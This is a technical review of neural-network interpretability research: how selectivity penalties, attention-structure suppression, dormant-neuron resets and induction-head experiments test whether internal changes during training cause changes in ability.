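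They trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and two other convolutional networks, ResNet20 and a version of VGG16, on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks with different seeds. In ResNet18, α = −1 lowered the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Below α = −3.5, accuracy fell as the penalty grew stronger.

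The CIFAR-10 networks didn't improve, but they stayed nearly as accurate after losing most of their selectivity. ResNet20 lost no accuracy when its mean selectivity index fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. VGG16 lost about 1 point when its index fell by a factor of 10.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest strength tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

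A network could avoid the penalty by spreading a class signal over several units, so that a weighted combination of units would be selective but no single unit would be. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which compares the activations of two networks while ignoring any difference that a rotation could produce. If the penalty had only rotated the selectivity away from individual units, penalised networks would resemble normal networks as closely as they resemble each other. They resembled normal networks less at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18.

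For the second check, they searched each layer for the set of directions with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. It remained higher than the selectivity of individual units.

Selectivity also seems to matter more in late layers than in early ones. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity in only the first three layers, ResNet18's accuracy still improved and ResNet20's was largely unaffected. When they penalised it in only the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a point at best and ResNet20 lost accuracy.

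### Suppressing selectivity at different times

If networks can do without much of their selectivity, it is unclear why they develop it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked when selectivity appears by training ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and measuring it after every epoch, or pass through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's modules, which are large groups of layers. It then fell within a few epochs and levelled off in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

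They also ablated the units of each module at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, this removed a larger share of the network's accuracy early in training than later. The pattern was less clear in the second. But in all three modules, at every epoch, removing random units reduced accuracy more than removing selective ones.

To test whether early selectivity helps a network learn, Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty to the first three modules with α = −20 and varied when it began. Networks penalized from the start reached much lower accuracy on both training images and new ones. If the penalty began after one epoch or later, the networks did nearly as well as normal ones.

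Most of these runs lasted 20 epochs instead of the usual 90. In a 60-epoch test, networks that had the penalty throughout never caught up, but a network that had it for only the first four epochs recovered its lost accuracy by about epoch 20.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is essential for successful training. The recovery suggests that this conclusion is too strong, since a network can miss the normal selective phase and still catch up. Perhaps a network needs a selective phase at some point and goes through it after the penalty ends. Or perhaps a strong penalty pushes a network with random weights into a poor state that it can't leave while the penalty lasts. Tracking selectivity after the penalty ends could help distinguish these explanations, because only the first requires selectivity to rise before accuracy recovers.

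Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs lowered accuracy, even when the reward was mild and lasted for only one epoch.

Why selectivity appears so early is less certain. Ranadive and colleagues found that the activations of early and late modules are unusually similar in the first few epochs, and suggest that the network is nearly linear during this period. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers. Early units might therefore learn crude class signals that later layers pass on until the network develops better features. This explanation fits the measurements, but the experiments with the penalty don't test it.

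### How the two studies fit together

At first sight, the studies seem to conflict. Leavitt and Morcos applied their penalty from the first step of training, which is exactly when Ranadive and colleagues found it harmful. Most of the difference comes down to strength:

| Network | α | When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (Leavitt and Morcos) | −1 | Throughout | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
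| ResNet18 (Leavitt and Morcos) | −3 | Throughout | No detectable change |
| ResNet18 (Leavitt and Morcos) | Beyond −3.5 | Throughout | Fell increasingly |
| ResNet-50 (Ranadive and colleagues) | −1 | From the start | Little difference |
| ResNet-50 (Ranadive and colleagues) | −20 | From the start | Much lower |
| ResNet-50 (Ranadive and colleagues) | −20 | First four epochs only | Lower at first, then recovered |
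| ResNet-50 (Ranadive and colleagues) | −20 | From the end of epoch 1 or later | Close to normal |

A mild penalty is harmless or helpful even when applied from the start of training. A very strong one is harmful if applied from the start, but not if introduced after the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues also penalised ResNet18 and ResNet34 with α = −20, and again found that starting at epoch 0 was worse than starting at epoch 5.

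But the values of α aren't directly comparable between the two studies. Ranadive and colleagues didn't penalize selectivity in the last module, and Leavitt and Morcos had found late layers to be more sensitive. That may partly explain why ResNet-50 tolerated a penalty of −20 that started late in training, when weaker penalties had damaged the earlier networks. The comparison between start times within ResNet-50 avoids this problem because only the timing differs.

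The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Ari Morcos is an author of the original ablation study and both studies that used the penalty, and Matthew Leavitt is an author of the two penalty studies.

### Is it the selectivity or the penalty?

These experiments directly measure the effect of adding a penalty. To attribute that effect to selectivity, one has to assume that the penalty affects accuracy only by changing selectivity. This is a strong assumption, because the penalty influences every weight update while it is applied.

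If a ResNet18 with a mean index of 0.12 is as accurate as one with 0.35, the network doesn't need an index of 0.35, whatever else the penalty changed. Gains and losses in accuracy are harder to interpret. The 2-point gain at α = −1 might come from lower selectivity, or from the kind of benefit that many mild regularisers provide. The damage from an early penalty of −20 could also have other causes.

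The penalty may have outweighed the classification loss. A network that divides its probability equally among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With α = −20, reducing the mean selectivity index by 0.35 lowers the loss by 7. At the start of training, the network could therefore lower its loss as much by making its units respond more evenly across classes as by learning to classify every image perfectly.

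Another possible problem is that the index doesn't measure class selectivity well when a batch has few images per class. Leavitt and Morcos calculated it separately for each minibatch, the group of images used for one weight update. Their minibatches contained 20 or more images per class on average. Ranadive and colleagues trained on minibatches of 256 images from 1,000 classes, so a random minibatch would include only about 226 classes, most with a single image. If they also calculated the index on each minibatch, a unit would get a high score for responding strongly to any one image. The penalty would then discourage units from distinguishing between individual images, which is a much broader restriction than discouraging class selectivity.

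A network can also lower the index without losing any information. If the unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on other classes adds 8 to all its activations, its index falls from 0.5 to (11 − 9)/(11 + 9) = 0.1, and the next layer can simply subtract the 8. Added constants are unlikely to explain Leavitt and Morcos's results. When they searched for selective directions, they first subtracted each direction's lowest value, which removes any such constant. They also measured the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one class. This share fell too, and adding a constant can't change it.

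They tested other side effects mainly in networks with raised selectivity. Rewarding selectivity had left many units in ResNet20 permanently inactive, which could have explained the loss of accuracy, but accuracy still collapsed when they switched to a nonlinearity that prevents this. They also ruled out that units had become selective merely by being inactive on most images. Neither check explains why lowering selectivity might help or harm.

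Side effects of this kind are common. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), two standard penalties on the size of the weights concentrated a network's work in a few hub neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports that a general sparsity penalty made neurons more selective about their inputs. When Zhou and colleagues randomly silenced units in one layer of AlexNet during training, class information spread across that layer, but units in the layer below became more important to particular classes.

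Selectivity is also tied to other properties of a network, such as its robustness. According to Ranadive and colleagues, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, found that rewarding selectivity made networks more robust to images altered to fool them, while penalising it made them more robust to natural distortions. In their own experiments, Ranadive and colleagues found that networks penalised from the start predicted a few classes too often in the early epochs. This imbalance might be how losing selectivity harms networks, or it might be a separate effect of the penalty.

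A sham penalty would help to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could penalise selectivity for something unrelated to the labels, such as an image's overall brightness, and adjust the strength until it changed the weights by about as much as the real penalty does. If the sham penalty did as much damage as the real one when applied from epoch 0, but none when applied from epoch 1, the damage would have little to do with class selectivity. Researchers could also shuffle the labels before calculating the selectivity index. If the penalty then did the same harm, class selectivity couldn't explain the original result.

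Reducing selectivity in several ways would also help. If accuracy depended on the level of selectivity and not on the method, side effects of any one method would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could also start the penalty at several points within the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity had already risen after 2,000 minibatches of 128 images, about a fifth of an epoch. If early selectivity is what matters, a penalty that begins soon after this rise should do much less harm than one applied from the start.

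### Later work and language models

By late 2026, no published study appears to have applied this selectivity penalty to a language model. The closest experiments penalise "monosemantic" neurons, which respond to a single recognisable feature, such as French text. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) did this in BERT and other small networks in *Learning from Emergence*. They argue that simply blocking such neurons during training instead makes a network more monosemantic.

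In a sequel, *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), most of the same researchers trained Pythia language models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, for a tenth of the usual number of steps. They scored each activation *z* by its squared distance from the neuron's average *z̄*, divided by the neuron's variance *S*²:

score = (*z* − *z̄*)² / *S*²

An activation four standard deviations from the average scores 16. The training loss penalised roughly the highest-scoring 2% in two middle layers. The score measures how unusual an activation is, without reference to classes or concepts, so a neuron with rare, strong responses can score highly even if those responses have nothing in common. The penalised units were coordinates of the transformer's residual stream, not the hidden neurons of its MLP layers.

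The gains were small. When the largest model answered science questions without examples, its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.5%, but ordinary dropout reached 81.3%. On a harder science test, the models scored between 17% and 24% with or without the penalty, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The main results give one score per setting, with no spread across seeds. They are weak evidence about whether language models need selective neurons, although they suggest that a mild penalty of this kind doesn't ruin training.

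The premise of this work is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that larger Pythia models were less monosemantic and proposed that this decline helps them perform better. But *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that one population of neurons becomes more selective as models grow, while the rest stay unselective. Averaging over all neurons could hide the difference between these populations.

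The early peak in ResNet-50 may not carry over to language models either. *TopK Language Models* (2025) tracked neurons in a 24-layer transformer that allows only some of its neurons to be active at once. The most specialised neurons became more specialised as training continued, with no sign of an early peak. The unusual architecture may contribute to this. The study also didn't test whether the model needed these neurons.

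Most other research on selective neurons still intervenes on networks after training. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), for example, raises and lowers the activations of concept-selective neurons in language models. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) found 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy image noise, but restoring only those neurons didn't improve the reconstructed image.

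To repeat the training experiments on a language model, researchers would have to decide what counts as a class. The next token is the obvious choice because the model's task is to predict it, but most of the tens of thousands of possible tokens are rare, so a minibatch would contain few or no examples of many of them. Selectivity for broader classes, such as the language of a text, would be easier to measure, but a model could stop being selective for languages and remain highly selective for individual words.

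## If an internal change comes before a change in behaviour, did it cause it?

Researchers can save checkpoints during training to see whether a unit changes before the network gains or loses an ability. For example, class selectivity rises early in training, and induction heads form at about the time that language models get better at in-context learning. This timing does not by itself show that the internal change caused the change in behaviour.

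A later event can't cause an earlier one, so the change in behaviour didn't cause the internal change. But a confounder, such as falling loss or growing weights, might have caused both. Suppose attention heads specialise at step 20,000 and the model's grammar improves at step 30,000. Growing weights might have sharpened the model's attention first and later improved its grammar by another route, in which case the specialised heads contributed nothing to the grammar.

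The observed order can also depend on how researchers measure the two changes. A model's preference for grammatical sentences might strengthen for thousands of training steps before it is strong enough to change any answers. Researchers who measured only accuracy would date the improvement too late, and an attention head that formed in the meantime would seem to have formed before the improvement began.

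Retraining the network with the internal change blocked or encouraged can distinguish three roles:

| Role of the internal change | Effect of blocking it | Effect of encouraging it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The ability develops later, less fully or not at all | The ability may develop earlier or more fully |
| By-product | None | None |
| Competitor | The ability develops earlier or more fully | The ability develops later or less fully |

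If researchers block an internal change and the network develops the ability another way, the change can look like a by-product even though it is the usual cause. An internal change can also help one ability and compete with another.

### Attention heads that follow grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads in BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. In trained BERT models, some heads specialise in one grammatical relation. In "she builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "builds" and another might link "nests" to "ugly". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

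To measure it, they treat each head's strongest link to or from a word as a guess at which word it grammatically depends on. They pick the best head for each type of relation and compute the share of correct guesses. To control the structure during training, they add a term to the loss:

*L*(*x*) = *L*_MLM(*x*) + λ Σᵢ Σ_{*x*ⱼ ∈ *D*(*x*ᵢ)} γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = max α_ij + max α_ji

Here *L*_MLM is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, *D*(*x*ᵢ) is the set of words that depend on word *x*ᵢ, and α_ij is one head's attention from word *i* to word *j*. Each maximum is over all heads in all layers. If the strongest attention between two related words is 0.6 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, γ is 0.9. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it.

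In three normal training runs, the share of correct guesses jumped at a consistent point. Soon afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets an item right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%. Both jumps happened during a steep drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

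Chen and colleagues found the same jumps when they used continuous measures instead of accuracy, and when they tracked training by the size of the weights instead of the number of steps. The jumps are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of accuracy scores or of a burst of unusually large weight updates. But a third change could still have caused both the internal change and the change in behaviour.

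A comparison of finished models gave no sign of a causal link. Across 25 BERT models with different seeds, the amount of structure did not correlate significantly with either the loss or the BLiMP score. With 25 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 in size to be significant, so this comparison could have missed a weak one. (The R² values that Chen and colleagues report, −2,821 and −317, can't come from an ordinary line fitted to these points, so they don't show how weak the relationship is.)

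Retraining gave a different picture. The table shows averages over three seeds:

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

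Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 13-point difference at 300,000 steps has a standard error of about 7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the models without it still did better than guessing, so they developed some grammatical ability in another way.

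Promoting the structure made the loss much worse and brought little or no gain on BLiMP. In these runs, grammatical ability jumped while the structure was still increasing, which suggests that a model needs a certain amount of structure and gains little from more.

A threshold like this could explain why the 25 models showed no correlation. Suppose BLiMP accuracy rises from 62% to 75% as the share of correct guesses rises from 20% to 40%, and then stays at 75%. If all 25 models have shares between 45% and 55%, the share won't correlate with accuracy, even though the structure adds 13 points to each model's accuracy. A comparison across runs can reveal a dependence only if the runs differ enough in the supposed cause.

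The structure also seems to compete with another way of predicting words. When Chen and colleagues suppressed it, the steep fall in loss began earlier, at about step 6,000, and the loss was briefly lower than in normal training. These models first got better at using long stretches of context, and their attention depended less on how close a word was. The structure can therefore both cause grammatical ability and compete with whatever produces this early improvement.

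This led Chen and colleagues to try suppressing the structure only briefly. Models released from suppression after 3,000 steps developed it sooner than normal and had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage disappeared by 300,000. They chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Releasing the models at around step 6,000, during the early improvement, gave the worst results. After longer suppression, the usual jump in structure never occurred.

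Like the selectivity penalty, the penalty on attention may have other effects. Grammatically related words are often close together and useful for predicting each other, so a model that can't attend to them strongly may do badly whether or not it needs specialised heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related factor could be responsible, but point out that grammatical ability still followed the structure when they shifted its timing, which is better evidence than the order in normal training alone. Penalising attention to equally close but grammatically unrelated words would be a useful control.

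### Neurons that fall silent

A network that trains for a long time on changing tasks can become worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this "loss of plasticity". It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses skills it already had.

Neurons often fall silent as plasticity declines, and their silence could plausibly contribute to the decline. The training algorithm uses gradients to adjust each weight. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every input, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect its output. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so the algorithm doesn't change them and the neuron tends to stay silent.

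Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error. They gave neuron *i* the score

*s*ᵢ = (average of |*h*ᵢ| over inputs) / (average of |*h*| over inputs and all neurons in the layer)

where *h* is a neuron's activation. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. With τ = 0.01, for example, a neuron that averages 0.02 in a layer that averages 2 is just dormant.

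The share of dormant neurons rose steadily as agents learned to play Atari video games. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues changed the training. In an image classifier, dormancy fell when the labels stayed fixed but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. Game-playing agents still accumulated dormant neurons when they learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but not when the values they had to predict were also fixed. Changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause of dormancy in these agents.

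It is harder to establish whether dormancy then causes the loss of plasticity. Sokar and colleagues trained an agent until it had many dormant neurons, then trained it and a freshly initialised network on the same new targets. The fresh network kept improving while the old one got worse. But the two also differed in the size of their weights and everything else that training had changed.

Removing dormant neurons as they appeared did not affect the agents' scores. This shows that the neurons contributed nothing once dormant, but it does not show whether the agents would have learned more if the neurons had stayed active.

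Sokar and colleagues therefore developed ReDo, which periodically gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. They tested it on 17 games with five runs each. When they increased the number of weight updates per step of play, ordinary agents did much worse, but agents with ReDo improved. Performance collapsed when they instead reset the same number of neurons chosen at random or from among the most active.

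This control shows that the choice of neurons matters. But resetting random neurons destroys some that the agent is using, so it would do harm even if dormancy had nothing to do with plasticity. ReDo also adds new random weights, which may help in ways other than reducing dormancy.

### Do silent neurons explain the loss?

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, measured plasticity more directly. Every 5,000 training steps, they copied the network and gave the copy 2,000 steps to learn random new targets. They defined the plasticity of weights θ as

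*P*(θ) = *b* − average loss on the new targets after training from θ

where *b* is a fixed baseline. They did this for 128 agents with different tasks, images, optimisers and seeds.

The number of inactive units and the size of the weights each correlated positively with plasticity on some tasks and negatively on others. Lyle and colleagues argued that a real cause should correlate consistently with its effect, so neither quantity could be the explanation. They also found that networks often lost plasticity without having saturated units, which are stuck at a constant output.

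The second finding is the stronger evidence, because it shows that plasticity can decline without such units. A factor can be a cause even if its correlation with the effect changes sign. In the group's next study, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out that large weights can slow learning, but that weights stop growing when so many neurons are silent that gradients no longer reach the weights. A badly damaged network may therefore have smaller weights than a healthier one. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) describes a similar effect with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Dormant neurons receive no gradient to counteract the shrinking, so their weights keep getting smaller.

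Silent neurons can also be one result of a larger problem. The 2023 study found an example in a small network that had to memorise new random labels. When the labels suddenly changed, Adam, a widely used optimiser, made updates that were far too large. Most neurons fell silent and the network could no longer learn the task. Changing Adam's settings prevented the collapse. We can't tell from the sequence alone how much of the damage came from the silent neurons and how much from other effects of the large updates.

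The 2024 study tested this more directly with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, so a neuron always passes on some gradient. When the researchers repeatedly randomised the labels of CIFAR-10 images, networks with leaky ReLU still lost plasticity, though slightly more smoothly. Preventing neurons from going completely silent was therefore not enough to preserve plasticity.

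Lyle and colleagues identify several other mechanisms, including growing weights and large target values. They also describe "zombie" units, which are active but do little. For example, a ReLU neuron whose total is always positive passes that total on unchanged, so it adds no nonlinearity to the network. No single remedy worked in every case. The most reliable was combining LayerNorm, applied just before each nonlinear function, with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights.

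### Resetting little-used neurons

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provides the most extensive evidence that resets help. Its method, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets the least useful neurons, which in one 512-neuron layer meant about one neuron every 200 updates. It measures usefulness as the size of a neuron's activation times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time.

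One experiment trained networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, the network had to distinguish two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses. Ordinary networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, or worse. Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept their ability to learn over 5,000 tasks. In another experiment, a network learned 100 classes of images, five at a time. By the end, ordinary training was 5% less accurate than retraining from scratch, while continual backpropagation eliminated this gap. Both results are averages over 30 runs.

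However, the resets left almost no dead units (neurons that output zero on every test image), kept the weights from growing, and preserved the variety of the network's activations. The experiments show that resets preserve plasticity, but not which of these effects is responsible.

Results from other methods show more clearly that plasticity can change considerably without a matching change in the number of dead units. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels rearranged differently. With ordinary training, up to 25% of units were dead by the end. L2 regularisation reduced the loss of plasticity even though the number of dead units kept rising. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse, with about as many dead units as in ordinary training.

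ReDo also did worse in this study than in the Atari experiments. For a simulated four-legged robot, combining ReDo with L2 regularisation gave worse results than L2 alone. Dohare and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and the agent with ReDo appears to have had a weaker L2 penalty.

### Plasticity research in 2025 and 2026

Weight growth has also failed as a general explanation for loss of plasticity. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) found that the weights of a deep linear network grew steadily without any such loss.

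The best evidence from language models comes from *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* by Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026). They trained transformers of 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, and the smaller ones did so sooner.

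In the 53-million-parameter model, dormancy rose until more than 95% of the neurons in one MLP layer were dormant. The 106-million-parameter model had a similar layer. But in the 12-million-parameter model, dormancy didn't increase after the fifth cycle, although the model kept losing plasticity and lost more of it than the two larger models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues say that their measurements are only correlational and that researchers have not agreed on the causes.

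Recent work treats dormancy as one mechanism among several. *SingularClip* (2026) lists it alongside out-of-date optimiser statistics and a falling effective learning rate. *Load Balancing Neurons* reports that most of the methods it compares keep dormancy near zero, so dormancy can explain little of the difference between them. It proposes measuring how often neurons fire instead. In agents that learn together, *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) found that resets worked better when the neurons were chosen by a criterion other than dormancy.

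Plasticity loss also depends on how abrupt the changes are. Lyle and colleagues found in 2024 that networks lost little plasticity when only 1% of labels changed at a time, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also found less plasticity loss when changes were gradual.

Together, these studies suggest that dormant neurons sometimes cause a loss of plasticity and are sometimes mainly a by-product. A ReLU network whose neurons are nearly all silent can hardly learn, so dormancy must do harm in extreme cases, but networks also lose plasticity without dormant neurons.

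### Observing without intervening

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) studied the development of grammar without changing anything inside the model. They trained language models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP every 100 steps. From each sentence in a BLiMP pair, they picked out the phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" in one and "this sketches" in the other. They called a pair exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

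On five grammatical phenomena, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed pairs. There were up to three seeds for each phenomenon, and in most cases the delay was significantly longer than the delays from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes.

The study also found that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences generally became easier to tell apart by the models' activations. In a few attention heads, the word that had to take the correct form attended more strongly to the word that determined that form, as "perform" might attend to "students" in "the students perform".

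These results show that accuracy on exposed pairs rises first for these phenomena, and they identify heads worth testing, but they don't show that exposure causes the earlier success. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which could make those pairs easier, and the random splits don't control for this. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, even if only after the model had learned to get the pair right. Muckatira and colleagues also dropped the only other eligible phenomenon because it showed no delay, so the selection favours phenomena with delays.

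The internal changes are even harder to interpret. For each phenomenon, the study compares the model at step 100 with the model when it reaches 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs. Between those points the model improves at predicting text in general, so many internal measures would change even if they had nothing to do with grammar. Muckatira and colleagues say that the changes accompany the improvement, not that they cause it.

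Researchers could test the role of exposure by removing a random selection of the phrases from the training text and retraining the model. They could test the role of the heads by penalising attention between the two relevant words during training, as Chen and colleagues did, and checking whether accuracy on unexposed pairs still rises.

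## Do induction heads give rise to in-context learning?

In-context learning is when a language model uses earlier text in its input to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model may infer from the first two pairs that the next word should be a capital city. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed that one kind of attention head, the induction head, might be responsible for most of this ability. Induction heads form suddenly, early in training, just as models become much better at using long inputs. Researchers have since tested the connection by ablating heads, fixing activations throughout training, and retraining models in ways that reward copying less.

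### How the induction circuit works

Take the text "Mrs Dursley nodded to Mrs", and treat each word as one token. An induction circuit predicts "Dursley" with two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Dursley", it records in the running list that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" looks for a position whose previous token was "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
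3. The induction head copies the identity of that token to the current position, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

The circuit normally takes two layers because the induction head has to read what the previous-token head wrote. It stores no facts about the Dursleys. The same three steps work on any tokens, including random ones, and researchers use this to detect induction heads. They give the model *s* random tokens, followed by the same tokens again, and compute

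prefix-matching score = (1/(*s* − 1)) Σᵢ *A*(*s* + *i* → *i* + 1)

where *i* runs from 1 to *s* − 1 and *A* is the head's attention from one position to another. Position *s* + *i* holds the second copy of token *i*, and position *i* + 1 holds the token that followed the first copy. A head that always puts all its attention in the right place scores 1. The score only measures where a head attends, so a true induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

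### The evidence from 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is late in a text than near its beginning. Researchers now often call this the token-loss difference:

TLD = *L*₅₀ − *L*₅₀₀

Here *L*₅₀ and *L*₅₀₀ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. Many other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, the ability to do a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose the token-loss difference because it is more general, and noted that it can't isolate particular behaviours.

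In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't build the circuit, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

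The models' predictions also changed as they would if the models were copying earlier text. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues give six arguments, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

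| Argument | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlation, in models of all sizes |
| An altered architecture shifts when both appear | Intervention on how the heads form, most convincing in small models |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Ablation, in small models only |
| The same heads also take part in more abstract pattern matching | Examples |
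| The mechanism could extend to inexact matches | Reasoning from the circuit in small models |
| Small and large models show similar patterns | Extrapolation |

The ablations were the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. But as Barez and colleagues point out, ablations can't show that the formation of induction heads caused in-context learning to develop.

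The altered architecture comes closer to testing this. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at position *j* with the one before it:

new *k*ⱼ = σ(α)*k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α))*k*ⱼ₋₁

The model learns α during training, and σ(α) is between 0 and 1. These "smeared" keys let a head find the token that came after "Mrs" without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner.

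This is good evidence that making induction easier makes the token-loss difference rise earlier, but weaker evidence about in-context learning in general. Smeared keys give every head information about the previous token, so they could also help mechanisms other than induction. Because text is full of repeated phrases, a model that learned only to copy would also improve its token-loss difference.

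Olsson and colleagues discussed a possible confounder for the original coincidence. Models might learn at this point to combine information across layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They called their overall case circumstantial, and for large models they relied mainly on correlations.

### Fixing activations throughout training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the circuit forms in a much simpler setting. They trained two-layer transformers without MLP layers to match handwritten characters to labels. Each input shows two characters, each followed by its label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model has to give that character's label. Labels are random in each input, so the model can't memorise which label belongs to which character.

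Accuracy first levelled off at about 50%, when the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in the input but not to tell which was right. It then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

All eight heads in the second layer behaved at least somewhat like induction heads. Ablating any one of them in the finished model had almost no effect, except that removing Head 3 lowered accuracy to around 98%. Ablating one head at a time hid their redundancy. When Singh and colleagues kept only Head 3, accuracy was also around 98%, so the seven weaker heads together performed about as well as the strongest one alone.

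Redundancy among the heads in the finished model did not show whether the network had needed several of them to learn the task. Singh and colleagues therefore retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout, once for each of the eight heads. Every network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training task, so the extra heads were not necessary for learning it, although learning was slower without them.

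Singh and colleagues also investigated why the improvement is so sudden. They used clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. A small mathematical example shows why this is informative. Suppose a model has to learn three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, but its error depends only on their product:

loss = ½(target − *abc*)²

The gradient for *a* is proportional to *bc*. If *b* and *c* both start at 0.1, that gradient is only a hundredth of what it would be if both were 1. All three grow slowly at first, and then the loss drops quickly once they are large enough to speed up each other's growth. If a researcher fixes *b* and *c* at their final values, *a* improves smoothly from the start.

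The induction circuit behaved similarly. Singh and colleagues identified three parts that have to develop together: passing information from each token to the next position, matching the current character to its earlier copy, and copying the label to the output. When they supplied a perfect previous-token attention pattern, the sudden improvement remained. When they clamped everything except the copying of the label, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. Clamping everything except the matching step also made learning much smoother.

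The same technique explained why some datasets delay the jump. Adding more kinds of character slowed the matching step but not the copying step, and adding more labels did the opposite. Tracking only when the whole circuit appeared would not have shown which step was delayed.

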